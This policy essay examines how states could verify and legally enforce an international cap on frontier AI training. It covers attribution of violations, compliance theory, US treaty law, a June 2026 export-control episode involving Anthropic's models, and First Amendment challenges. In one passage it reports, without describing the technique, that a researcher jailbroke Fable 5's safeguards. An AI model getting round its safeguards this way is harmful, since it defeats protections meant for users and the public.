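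The value of having no deal matters even more. It is 0 in the model, but a state that expects to win a race may value its freedom to continue. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, described both countries as seeking a decisive advantage and noted Trump's repeated claim that the nation that leads on AI "wins". If having no deal were worth 3 points to B, it would join only if A's promise had a greater than 0.9 chance of holding. If it were worth 5, no improvement in A's laws or inspections could persuade B to join, because mutual restraint is worth only 4 even when A's promise is certain to hold.

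A state that fears the race itself would reason the opposite way. If B loses 4 points when there is no deal, it does better by joining whenever the chance is above 0.2. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues similarly that a race to build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be so dangerous for everyone that no state would want to build it if it had even limited trust that others were not doing so. A treaty would then need little enforcement.

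That argument treats each state as a single rational actor. A company that keeps the profits from a more capable model and bears only a small share of the danger could still want to exceed a cap that its government sincerely wants to uphold. So B would have to consider A's companies separately from A's government, even if every government saw the danger the same way.

### Ordered, tolerated or hidden

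Suppose both states have joined and B learns of a run in A at three times the cap. B's next move depends on whether A's government ordered the run, knew about it and did nothing, or didn't know. The treaty may still be worth keeping if the company hid the run and A acts quickly once it finds out, but if A's government ordered the run, its promise was worth nothing.

Governments have used private companies to get around treaties before. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's trade lawyers devised an arrangement in which private Japanese producers "volunteered" to limit their sales in the United States. Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On Compliance* that Washington imposed no official quota, though the producers might well have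 expected one if they had refused. Under the strict rules on attribution, a government that works through hints and private understandings can leave its treaty partners able to prove little against it.

B may suspect the government anyway. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Large military contracts with American developers give more grounds for such suspicions.

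Some verification research avoids the question by preparing for the worst case. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that states will be closely involved in the largest AI projects and that well-resourced governments will be the ones trying to evade checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers more kinds of possible violator, distinguishing secret state projects from known and generally law-abiding developers, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and from rogue researchers with few resources. Governments can agree to inspect a known developer, but the main difficulty with a secret project is discovering that it exists. Checks that could expose a government's secret project should also catch most companies, but B couldn't tell from them whether a company had acted alone.

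Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations by companies on their territory. A government can usually be expected to notice such a violation before foreign inspectors do. If it reports the company, the company is probably to blame, but if it stays silent, the government may be complicit. The same reasoning applies to a cloud provider that rents chips to a developer.

The next table illustrates the test with invented figures. B starts with a rough estimate for each explanation and revises it based on whether A reported the run promptly.

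| Explanation | B's first estimate | Chance that A would report promptly | B's estimate after a prompt report | B's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government ordered the run | 20% | 5% | 3% | 29% |
| The government tolerated it | 30% | 10% | 9% | 41% |
| The company hid it | 50% | 60% | 88% | 30% |

The revised estimate for each explanation is the share of all reports, or of all silences, that it would produce. The chance of a hidden run followed by a prompt report is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the total chance of a prompt report is 0.34, so the revised estimate for a hidden run after a prompt report is 0.30 / 0.34, or 88 per cent. Silence is harder to interpret, because a company may simply have fooled its regulator.

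The test also becomes weaker once A knows that B is using it. A government could tolerate a run, let the company finish the model and then report the company before B finds out. If governments that tolerate runs reported them half the time instead of a tenth of the time, a prompt report would leave B only 65 per cent confident that the company had hidden the run from its government. B would need to look at what A does next, especially whether A lets the company keep and use the model.

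Accepting incapacity as an excuse creates the same temptation. If B forgives every breach that A blames on a company, A's easiest way to cheat is to understaff its regulator and ask no questions. Officials could then truthfully deny knowing about the run. A court ruling or a failed vote is a better excuse because it leaves a public record that B can read, although B may still wonder how hard A's lawyers fought the case. If A says its regulator noticed nothing, B has to ask how the regulator could have missed the run. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. The larger the run, the harder it is for a well-equipped government to claim it saw no sign of it.

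International fisheries show that governments sometimes choose not to check whether their own fishermen comply with an agreement. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) describes poor compliance with agreements made under eleven fisheries commissions. Monitoring catches was expensive, but the rich countries that were often the main violators could have afforded it. They saw little reason to press their own fishermen to obey rules that other countries' fishermen would probably ignore.

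People inside a project may give B better evidence than either government's statements. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers and managers would know about an unreported run, construction workers and chip suppliers would know about an unreported data centre, and officials would know if their government had ordered either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would protect whistleblowers who report hidden chips or data centres, void contracts that silence them, and make mistreating them a treaty violation. B might then learn something about A's government from how it treats an engineer who speaks out, even if the engineer doesn't know who ordered the run. B would probably use spies as well. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that intelligence agencies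 will watch rival countries' AI researchers for changes in behaviour that suggest a secret project.

B will often have to act before it knows the answer. Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly severe steps, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. B could then ask for more intrusive inspections or a temporary shutdown of the chips in question, and impose a partial penalty while doubt remains. The penalty is meant to stop a state from committing a serious violation through several ambiguous ones.

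Letting small breaches pass may encourage larger ones. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required certain radars to be on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union placed some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union later built another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought the lack of an American response had encouraged it. A government that wanted to test B could let a company exceed the cap by 10 per cent and see how B reacted.

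### Why states break treaties

B's suspicion should also depend on why states usually break treaties. Chayes and Chayes argue that deliberate violations are rare. Governments negotiate treaties to fit their own interests, and their officials then tend to follow the rules from habit and a sense of obligation instead of constantly recalculating the benefits. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how often states comply, so they offer this tendency as a working assumption. In their view, most apparent breaches come from ambiguous wording, limited capacity or the time needed for social and economic change. Political scientists call this the managerial view, because it treats a breach as a problem for the parties to solve together.

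The view fits treaties about private conduct particularly well. Chayes and Chayes give the example of an agreement to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent. A government can carry it out only by regulating power stations and drivers, which takes money and expertise as well as good intentions. A training cap would require the same, and its wording could also cause honest disputes. Developers and regulators might disagree over whether to count the computing used to generate training data, or how to add up work spread over several data centres. It would make sense for B to clarify the rule and perhaps help A's regulator, since punishment would do little to fix unclear wording or a lack of money or expertise.

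Downs and colleagues accept that states usually comply with treaties but doubt that this is good news. In their analogy, a school board member counts the mistakes at school concerts and concludes that rehearsals are useless, because orchestras that rehearse less make no more mistakes than the others. She overlooks that those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and they may avoid any that would require serious enforcement. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. On the enforcement view, deeper treaties need stronger punishments because states have more to gain by cheating on them.

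In one model, two countries would each set tariffs of 100 per cent if they did not cooperate. If one cheats on a treaty, the other punishes it by raising its own tariffs for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits of the treaty.

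The historical evidence is mixed. Most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before governments had ratified the Montreal Protocol, so high compliance partly reflected what companies were already doing. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded more, and its parties broke it repeatedly. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20 per cent larger than announced, which is hard to explain by confusion or incapacity. Some of the research that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed found that treaties work better when they contain enforcement mechanisms and concern trade or finance. Yet Downs and colleagues acknowledge that several arms treaties of the late Cold War and its aftermath made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. They discount these treaties because the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, which is reasonable but leaves few demanding treaties on which to test their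 theory.

By their measure, a cap of 10²⁹ FLOP that no developer expected to reach for years would be shallow. B would learn almost nothing from perfect compliance with it about whether A could stop a company whose next model was ready to train. A cap that forced the company to cancel that model would be deep, and A's government might have as much reason to ignore a violation as the company had to commit one. The managerial view is more useful for breaches that come from unclear rules or inexperienced regulators, and the enforcement view for those that A could have prevented. The United States and China both have the money and expertise to monitor a small number of very large developers, so B should rarely believe either if it claims it was unable to prevent a breach.

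The threat of punishment may persuade A's government to try harder and its legislators to pass the law, but it gives a judge no legal reason to uphold that law. The threat also depends on B still being able to punish A when it discovers the cheating. In the tariff model, the cheated country can always retaliate in the next period. But if a forbidden training run gave A a lasting lead, B might have lost the power to retaliate by the time it discovered the run.

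Rules against oil pollution by tankers show how better monitoring and enforcement can together get private companies to comply. From 1954 to 1978, treaty rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, with little success. Governments then agreed to require tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could check in port, and compliance became almost perfect. Mitchell, cited by Downs and colleagues, estimated that detaining a ship for a single day cost about $20,000, far more than the typical fine.

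An AI treaty could also set rules that are easier to inspect, for example on the equipment in large data centres. But other governments could punish a tanker's owner directly because the ship has to visit foreign ports to do business, while a data centre in A never leaves A's territory. B can refuse to buy the company's services or sell it chips, but it needs A's authorities to shut down the run.

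## Turning a treaty into duties on American companies

If the United States agreed to a training cap, it would have to join a binding agreement and place a legal duty on its developers. American law offers three ways to join, and each affects the companies differently.

### Three ways to join

International lawyers call almost any binding agreement between states a treaty, but the US Constitution uses the word only for agreements that need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The House of Representatives does not vote on them.

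A congressional-executive agreement goes through both houses as an ordinary bill. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993. The Senate vote was 61 to 38, five votes short of what a treaty would have needed. Congress also used this form in 1972 to approve an interim arms control agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. A simple majority isn't always enough, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The trade agreement didn't need those 60 votes because Congress had limited debate on trade deals in advance. Congress would have to do the same for an AI agreement to avoid the 60-vote requirement.

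A president can also make a sole executive agreement without Congress's approval, but it can rest only on powers the president already has. Those powers can be considerable. In 1981, to free the American hostages in Tehran, Jimmy Carter agreed to end American companies' lawsuits against Iran and send their claims to an international tribunal. An engineering firm that had sued Iran over unpaid bills challenged the arrangement, but the Supreme Court upheld it in Dames & Moore v. Regan. The justices relied on statutes covering foreign assets and on Congress's long acquiescence in presidents settling such claims.

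Presidents have no similar history of telling companies what they may build. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised the seizure.

| Form | Who must consent | Can it bind a company by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | The president and two-thirds of senators present | Only if courts can apply it directly, which is unlikely for a training cap |
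| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and both houses, usually including 60 senators | Yes, if the same bill sets out the companies' duties |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Only within the president's existing powers |

A congressional-executive agreement has a practical advantage for a training cap, apart from any difference in how long it and a Senate treaty would last. One bill can approve the agreement and write the companies' duties into law, as the 1993 act did for trade rules. A Senate treaty usually needs a separate law to impose those duties, which the House may refuse to pass.

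### Why a treaty may not be law in an American court

The Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land", but American courts apply a treaty directly only if it is self-executing, meaning that it takes effect as domestic law without further legislation. The leading modern case is Medellín v. Texas (2008). Texas police had arrested José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, for murder without telling him that he could contact his consulate, which a treaty on consular relations required them to do. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and owed them a fresh review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with the state by six votes to three.

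Nobody in the case disputed that the United States had an international duty to carry out the judgment, but the majority held that a Texas court did not have to apply it. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions in cases to which it is a party, and the majority read these words as a promise of future action by the political branches. Bush could not make the judgment binding on Texas courts by memorandum either, because only Congress can turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law. Congress did not act, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

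A promise to "take all appropriate measures" to prevent large training runs would almost certainly fail the same test, because it describes future action. Negotiators could try stronger wording, such as "no person shall carry out a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP", and the Senate could declare that it understood this to be self-executing. But most lawyers think a treaty cannot by itself create a federal crime or authorize public spending. Without penalties or paid inspectors, a cap would be weak, so Congress would still have to legislate.

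### Overriding the states

Once Congress has acted, state governments have little power to obstruct a treaty. Two federal courts held that a 1913 law protecting migratory birds exceeded Congress's powers. The United States then signed a bird treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued, claiming that it alone could regulate the birds within its borders. In Missouri v. Holland (1920), the Supreme Court upheld the law, holding that a valid treaty can support a statute that Congress might otherwise have no power to pass.

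Congress would rarely need that extra power for frontier AI, because it can already regulate interstate commerce. The precedent might help the government if a company argued that training a model purely for its own use was not commerce. But a treaty cannot override individual rights, so developers could still argue that a cap violated their freedom of speech.

Much of the binding law written specifically for American frontier developers, though, comes from the states. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state AI laws. The order cannot repeal them, so he told the Attorney General to sue states over laws the Attorney General considers unconstitutional, and he attached conditions to some federal funding, as Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's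 AI Executive Order* (2025) explains. He also told his advisers to work with Congress on a law that would override state AI laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

A treaty partner would want to know what Congress put in place of the state laws. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the main requirements of the California and New York laws and an Illinois bill into federal law, then override the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this plan as "reverse federalism". Under this plan, developers would already have federal duties, and Congress could add a training cap to them. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the treaty's implementing act would have to create reporting duties and penalties from scratch.

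The issue could also help a president win votes. Many developers want a single national standard, and a bill that combined that standard with a training cap would give them a reason to accept the cap.

### Three years late on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the United States a close precedent for a treaty that sends foreign inspectors into private companies. Some chemicals with ordinary industrial uses can also be used in weapons, so member states must declare the plants that handle them and open many of those plants to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

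The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. The Senate consented by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, the United States ratified the convention the next day, and it entered into force on 29 April. Members then had 30 days to make their first declarations, but the United States had no law requiring chemical companies to supply the information for them or let inspectors in.

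Congress took a year and a half to pass a law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly for reasons unrelated to chemical weapons. It first attached the legislation to a bill on sanctions over missile sales to Iran, which President Bill Clinton vetoed in June 1998 because of the sanctions. Congress then put the legislation into a large spending bill, which Clinton signed in October. The Commerce Department took another 14 months to publish its rules for companies.

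| Step | Date | Time since the convention bound the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The convention enters into force | 29 April 1997 | None |
| Implementing act becomes law | 21 October 1998 | 18 months |
| Commerce publishes its rules | 30 December 1999 | 32 months |
| First inspections of commercial plants | May 2000 | About 36 months |

For three years, the United States was bound by duties that it could not fully carry out, while inspectors visited chemical plants in other countries. The main American chemical industry association had supported the convention and helped negotiators work out the inspection procedures, so the companies were not the obstacle.

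A developer could exceed the treaty's cap on training runs in the three years before inspections began. Suppose its largest run is a tenth of the cap when the treaty takes effect, and it triples the size of its runs every year (an invented rate). Three years later, when American officials were just starting their inspections, its largest run would be 2.7 times the cap.

The United States avoided a gap between ratification and implementing law with the Genocide Convention. In 1986 the Senate consented on condition that the president wait for an implementing law before ratifying. The president signed that law in November 1988, and the United States ratified the convention three weeks later. A treaty partner that insisted on this order would wait longer for the United States to ratify, but the law would be in place when the treaty became binding on it.

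### Warrants, samples and a poisoned doorknob

The Senate's conditions and the 1998 act also shaped what inspectors could do. For a routine inspection, the government first asks the company for consent. If the company refuses, officials need an administrative warrant. To get one, they must show a judge that the inspection follows reasonable, neutral standards, but they don't have to suspect the company of anything. Another member can request a challenge inspection if it suspects cheating. If the company refuses that inspection, officials need a criminal warrant and must show probable cause. The convention accommodates these requirements by letting a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it grants access.

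Similar rules would suit routine visits to known data centres but would work less well for a secret run. If B's evidence came from its spies, B might not want to show it to an American judge, and without it the judge might have no grounds for a warrant.

Two other American limits are harder to reconcile with the convention. The president may refuse any inspection that could threaten national security, and no sample that inspectors collect in the United States may leave the country for analysis. Critics warned that other members would claim the same exceptions. In an AI treaty, a president could use a national security exception to keep inspectors out of any data centre also used for military work. A rule like the one on samples might require inspectors to examine training records in the United States, with equipment their hosts had approved.

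An unusual court test of the chemical weapons act arose from a personal dispute rather than industrial activity. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was having an affair with her husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the act, and she received a six-year prison sentence.

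In Bond v. United States (2014), all nine justices agreed that Bond's conviction could not stand. Six read the chemical weapons statute narrowly, saying they would not treat a local assault as a chemical weapons crime unless Congress said so more clearly. The other three thought the statute did cover Bond's attack, but that Congress had no power to pass a law that broad. The majority did not revisit Missouri v. Holland, so that precedent still stands. Federal law is much better suited to frontier model training than to Bond's attack, but Congress would still be wise to define exactly which training runs and people an AI law covers.

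### Eighteen days in June 2026

A president who did not want to wait for Congress would have to rely on existing law. In June 2026 the Trump administration showed how much it could do that way.

On 2 June, Trump signed the order that created voluntary reviews of powerful models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" after a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model next. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to these partners and that the order sets no timetable for public release.

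The order also bars reading this part as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The draft that Trump dropped in May lacked that clause, according to a separate Just Security analysis.

Anthropic announced two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), a researcher at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak), and Amazon's chief executive told the government about it. An administration official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

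On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it, until further notice, to get a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, could use either model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

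*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts a claim by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, all previously known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

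Members of Congress learned little from the department's public statements. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence and standards he had used, and whether he had skipped the public notice that the law requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control. They also asked whether other developers could expect the same treatment (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

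On 26 June, Lutnick let approved American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. He noted in his letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that access returned on 1 July.

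### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the breadth of the order to Anthropic was unprecedented. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but his order covered people of every foreign nationality.

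Export rules are hard to apply to a hosted model because users receive only answers from Anthropic's servers, never the model itself. The rules treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a request releases the technology behind the answer. The Commerce Department has said that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also excludes compiled programs from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

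The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, selling access to the model begins to resemble selling the technology. But compiled programs can also be copied with enough work, and that has not been enough to bring them under the rule, which weakens the argument.

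Rozenshtein thinks the government's position is at least plausible. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might cover an answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off every foreign user, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers. Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

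Emergency sanctions law is another possible basis for such duties, and the Treasury has already used it to bar companies from supplying some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from that law, and a model's answers might qualify.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that was building Fable 5 into its legal software, employed developers in Canada who lost access to the model. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the directive (*Legion Legaltech v. United States*). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion argued no existing export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The court therefore never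 decided whether access is an export, and the administration could try the same method again.

### The case that this is licensing

Critics from different parts of the political spectrum argue that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. By 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had described the supposedly voluntary programme as an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest argument. It argues that the government sets a standard, decides who gets early access and influences when the public can use a model, and that companies have seen what may happen if they refuse a request.

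OpenAI's behaviour supports this view. On the day Lutnick partly eased the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open release. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), officials also began deciding later that month which organisations could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

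Formally, the official had a point, because the law sets no penalty for a company that departs from the voluntary framework, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. The evidence that refusal brings punishment also comes from only one company, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk". A developer on better terms with the administration might expect gentler treatment. Even so, a company with a new model to sell might accept a month's delay rather than risk punishment.

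A treaty partner could be somewhat encouraged that the US government made a leading developer withdraw its best products within hours. But the controls came ten days after an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, and they ended 18 days later, after private negotiations.

Foreign officials would also struggle to verify a promise based on these standards, because outsiders cannot read them. The administration finished the voluntary framework by early August but did not publish it, and the threshold at which a model counts as covered is classified (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The legal group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain the document (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it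 allowed developers to share models with other governments.

### Could these powers cap training at home?

A training run in an American data centre involves no export. Nor is it an "in-country transfer", a term in Lutnick's letters that the regulations use for a change of user or use within a foreign country. If a developer keeps its model weights on American servers and lets only citizens and permanent residents work with them, the export rules give the Commerce Department almost nothing to license.

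The department could still make a training run harder by sending a developer a letter that forbids sharing weights with its foreign researchers, since weights are much more clearly controlled technology than answers are. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule would make it very hard for American companies to get the foreign talent they need. The rule might delay a run, but a developer with enough American staff could finish it.

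Controls on release would not enforce a cap on training either. A developer could train a model above the cap, keep it from the public and use it for its own research. Blocking sales would discourage expensive training runs by making their costs harder to recover. But as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observes, restrictions imposed just before release do not slow the development of more advanced models. Release controls would therefore do little for B if it fears what A could do with a powerful model in private.

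A president might turn to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress has to renew periodically. Joe Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a requirement that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Reporting would help a government monitor a cap on the size of training runs but would not impose one. The act also lets a president direct scarce materials and services to national defence, and an administration might argue that this power allows it to ration chips to keep runs small. That would be an odd use of a law meant to increase defence production. The Supreme Court has also said that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and a limit on such a valuable industry would surely qualify.

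The government can also put pressure on developers through federal contracts. An analysis in Lawfare argues that it can make a voluntary framework a condition of doing business with it. Officials could in principle refuse to buy from any developer that exceeded the cap. But a company that expected to earn more from a larger model than from government work could give up the contracts and exceed the cap anyway.

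Developers might agree to a cap voluntarily, but OpenAI's short delay is weak evidence that they would abandon a planned model at a president's request. Under the seabed ruling's standard, voluntary agreements would also not be enough. So whichever form of international agreement a president chose, a dependable cap on training would need an act of Congress. Anthropic supports a power to block the release of unsafe models, but that power would not by itself limit training.

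## How companies can challenge the rules in court

If Congress capped training runs, a developer that wanted to exceed the cap could ask a federal court to block the law. The United States would still be bound by the treaty while the court considered the case.

### From complaint to appeal

A company can sue only if it has standing, meaning that the rule harms it and a court could remedy the harm. A developer facing a training cap could easily show this, and it could sue before breaking the law if it faced a credible threat of punishment. People who thought the government was enforcing the cap too weakly usually could not sue. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court held that Texas and Louisiana could not sue to make federal officials arrest more immigrants. Most lawsuits over a cap would therefore come from people who wanted to loosen it.

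A company would probably start by asking for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stops the government from enforcing a rule until the court decides the case. The judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, and where the public interest lies. If the parties agree on the important facts, the judge can decide the case without a trial, by summary judgment. The loser can appeal to a panel of three judges, then ask the full appeals court to rehear the case, and then ask the Supreme Court to take it. Under some statutes, the case starts in a court of appeals instead of a trial court.

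The first steps in a court challenge can be quick. On 9 March 2026 Anthropic sued the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, and won a preliminary injunction 17 days later. The judgment took another five months.

### When an injunction breaks the treaty

Suppose A has promised that no training run in its territory will exceed the cap, and a developer there wins an injunction as quickly as Anthropic did. If the developer then starts a 100-day run, it will finish 117 days after suing, almost eight weeks before a court moving at the same pace would reach a judgment. An appeals court might later uphold the cap, but it could not undo the training. Lawyers disagree about whether a government can punish a company for what it did under an injunction that a higher court later overturned.

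State A could not excuse the breach by blaming the judge. If it had promised only to take all appropriate measures, however, it could argue that it had kept that promise by passing the law and defending it in court. Either way, State B would have to deal with a model that was already finished.

In Trump v. CASA (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges can generally block a policy only for the people who sued. An injunction might therefore exempt one developer from the cap while its rivals remain bound. But a single training run above the cap can break the treaty, and the rivals would have a strong reason to sue too. The Court did not decide whether judges can still set aside an agency's rule for everyone.

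The government can ask a higher court to suspend an injunction during an appeal. A judge who finds a mistake in an agency's decision can also leave the decision in force while the agency corrects the mistake. The Justice Department asked for this in Anthropic's case, according to *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff's (2026) live account of a July hearing. Its lawyer expected the Pentagon to fix any errors and reach the same decision. The judge instead set the original decision aside.

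A company that sues can get a state to hold off enforcing a law before any judge has ruled on it, as Elon Musk's company xAI did in Colorado. The state's AI act, then due to take effect on 30 June 2026, requires companies that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care against discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join its side on 24 April. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI then agreed to delay its request for an injunction until the state had written detailed rules. In return, Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on that request. A federal regulator worried about losing in court could make a similar deal over a training cap, and a treaty partner would then see a developer exempted from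 the cap without any court finding the law invalid.

The legal arguments in the Colorado case matter less for a treaty. xAI claims that the act violates free speech and equal protection, is too vague, and burdens commerce between states. The last claim works only against state laws, since Congress can regulate that commerce itself. The Justice Department argues that the act pushes developers to discriminate by race and sex, an argument that would not apply to a limit on the size of training runs. The department would also normally defend a federal statute.

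### Is training a model speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts examine some restrictions on speech much more strictly than others. The table shows how courts would likely treat several rules that an AI treaty might require. No court has yet ruled on a training cap or a general release licence.

| Rule | Likely review | What the government would have to show |
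|---|---|---|
| Cap on the computing used in training | Light or intermediate | At most, that the cap serves an important aim unrelated to speech and restricts little more speech than necessary |
| Duty to report facts, such as the size of a run | Light | A reasonable purpose and no undue burden |
| Duty to publish opinions on disputed subjects | Strict | That no less restrictive rule would achieve a compelling aim |
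| Release licence based on dangerous abilities | Probably intermediate | Clear standards and, probably, quick decisions that courts can review |
| Release licence based on a model's political views | Strict | That no less restrictive rule would achieve a compelling aim |
| Ban on publishing AI research | Strictest | A direct, immediate and irreparable threat |

A cap measured in FLOP limits how much computing a developer uses, regardless of what the finished model will write. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the litigation risks of AI rules, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They draw partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s without the export licence the government demanded. A federal court in California agreed that the program's source code was speech,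 but the case never produced a binding precedent.

A developer could answer by citing a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although the tax did not depend on what they printed. The developer would argue that it needs computing power to produce speech just as a newspaper needs ink, and that a cap, like the tax, falls on a few large companies. The government would reply that the cap targets dangerous abilities and covers a model that designs proteins as well as one that writes essays. The government's argument seems stronger, though a judge might still apply intermediate review instead of the lightest kind.

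xAI has also tested the rules on reporting. Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 2013 has required developers to publish a general summary of their training data. Courts usually apply a lenient test when the government makes companies disclose plain, uncontroversial facts. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that xAI wants to confine this test to advertising and similar commercial speech. If it succeeded, many other disclosure laws would be at risk, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A district court refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*.

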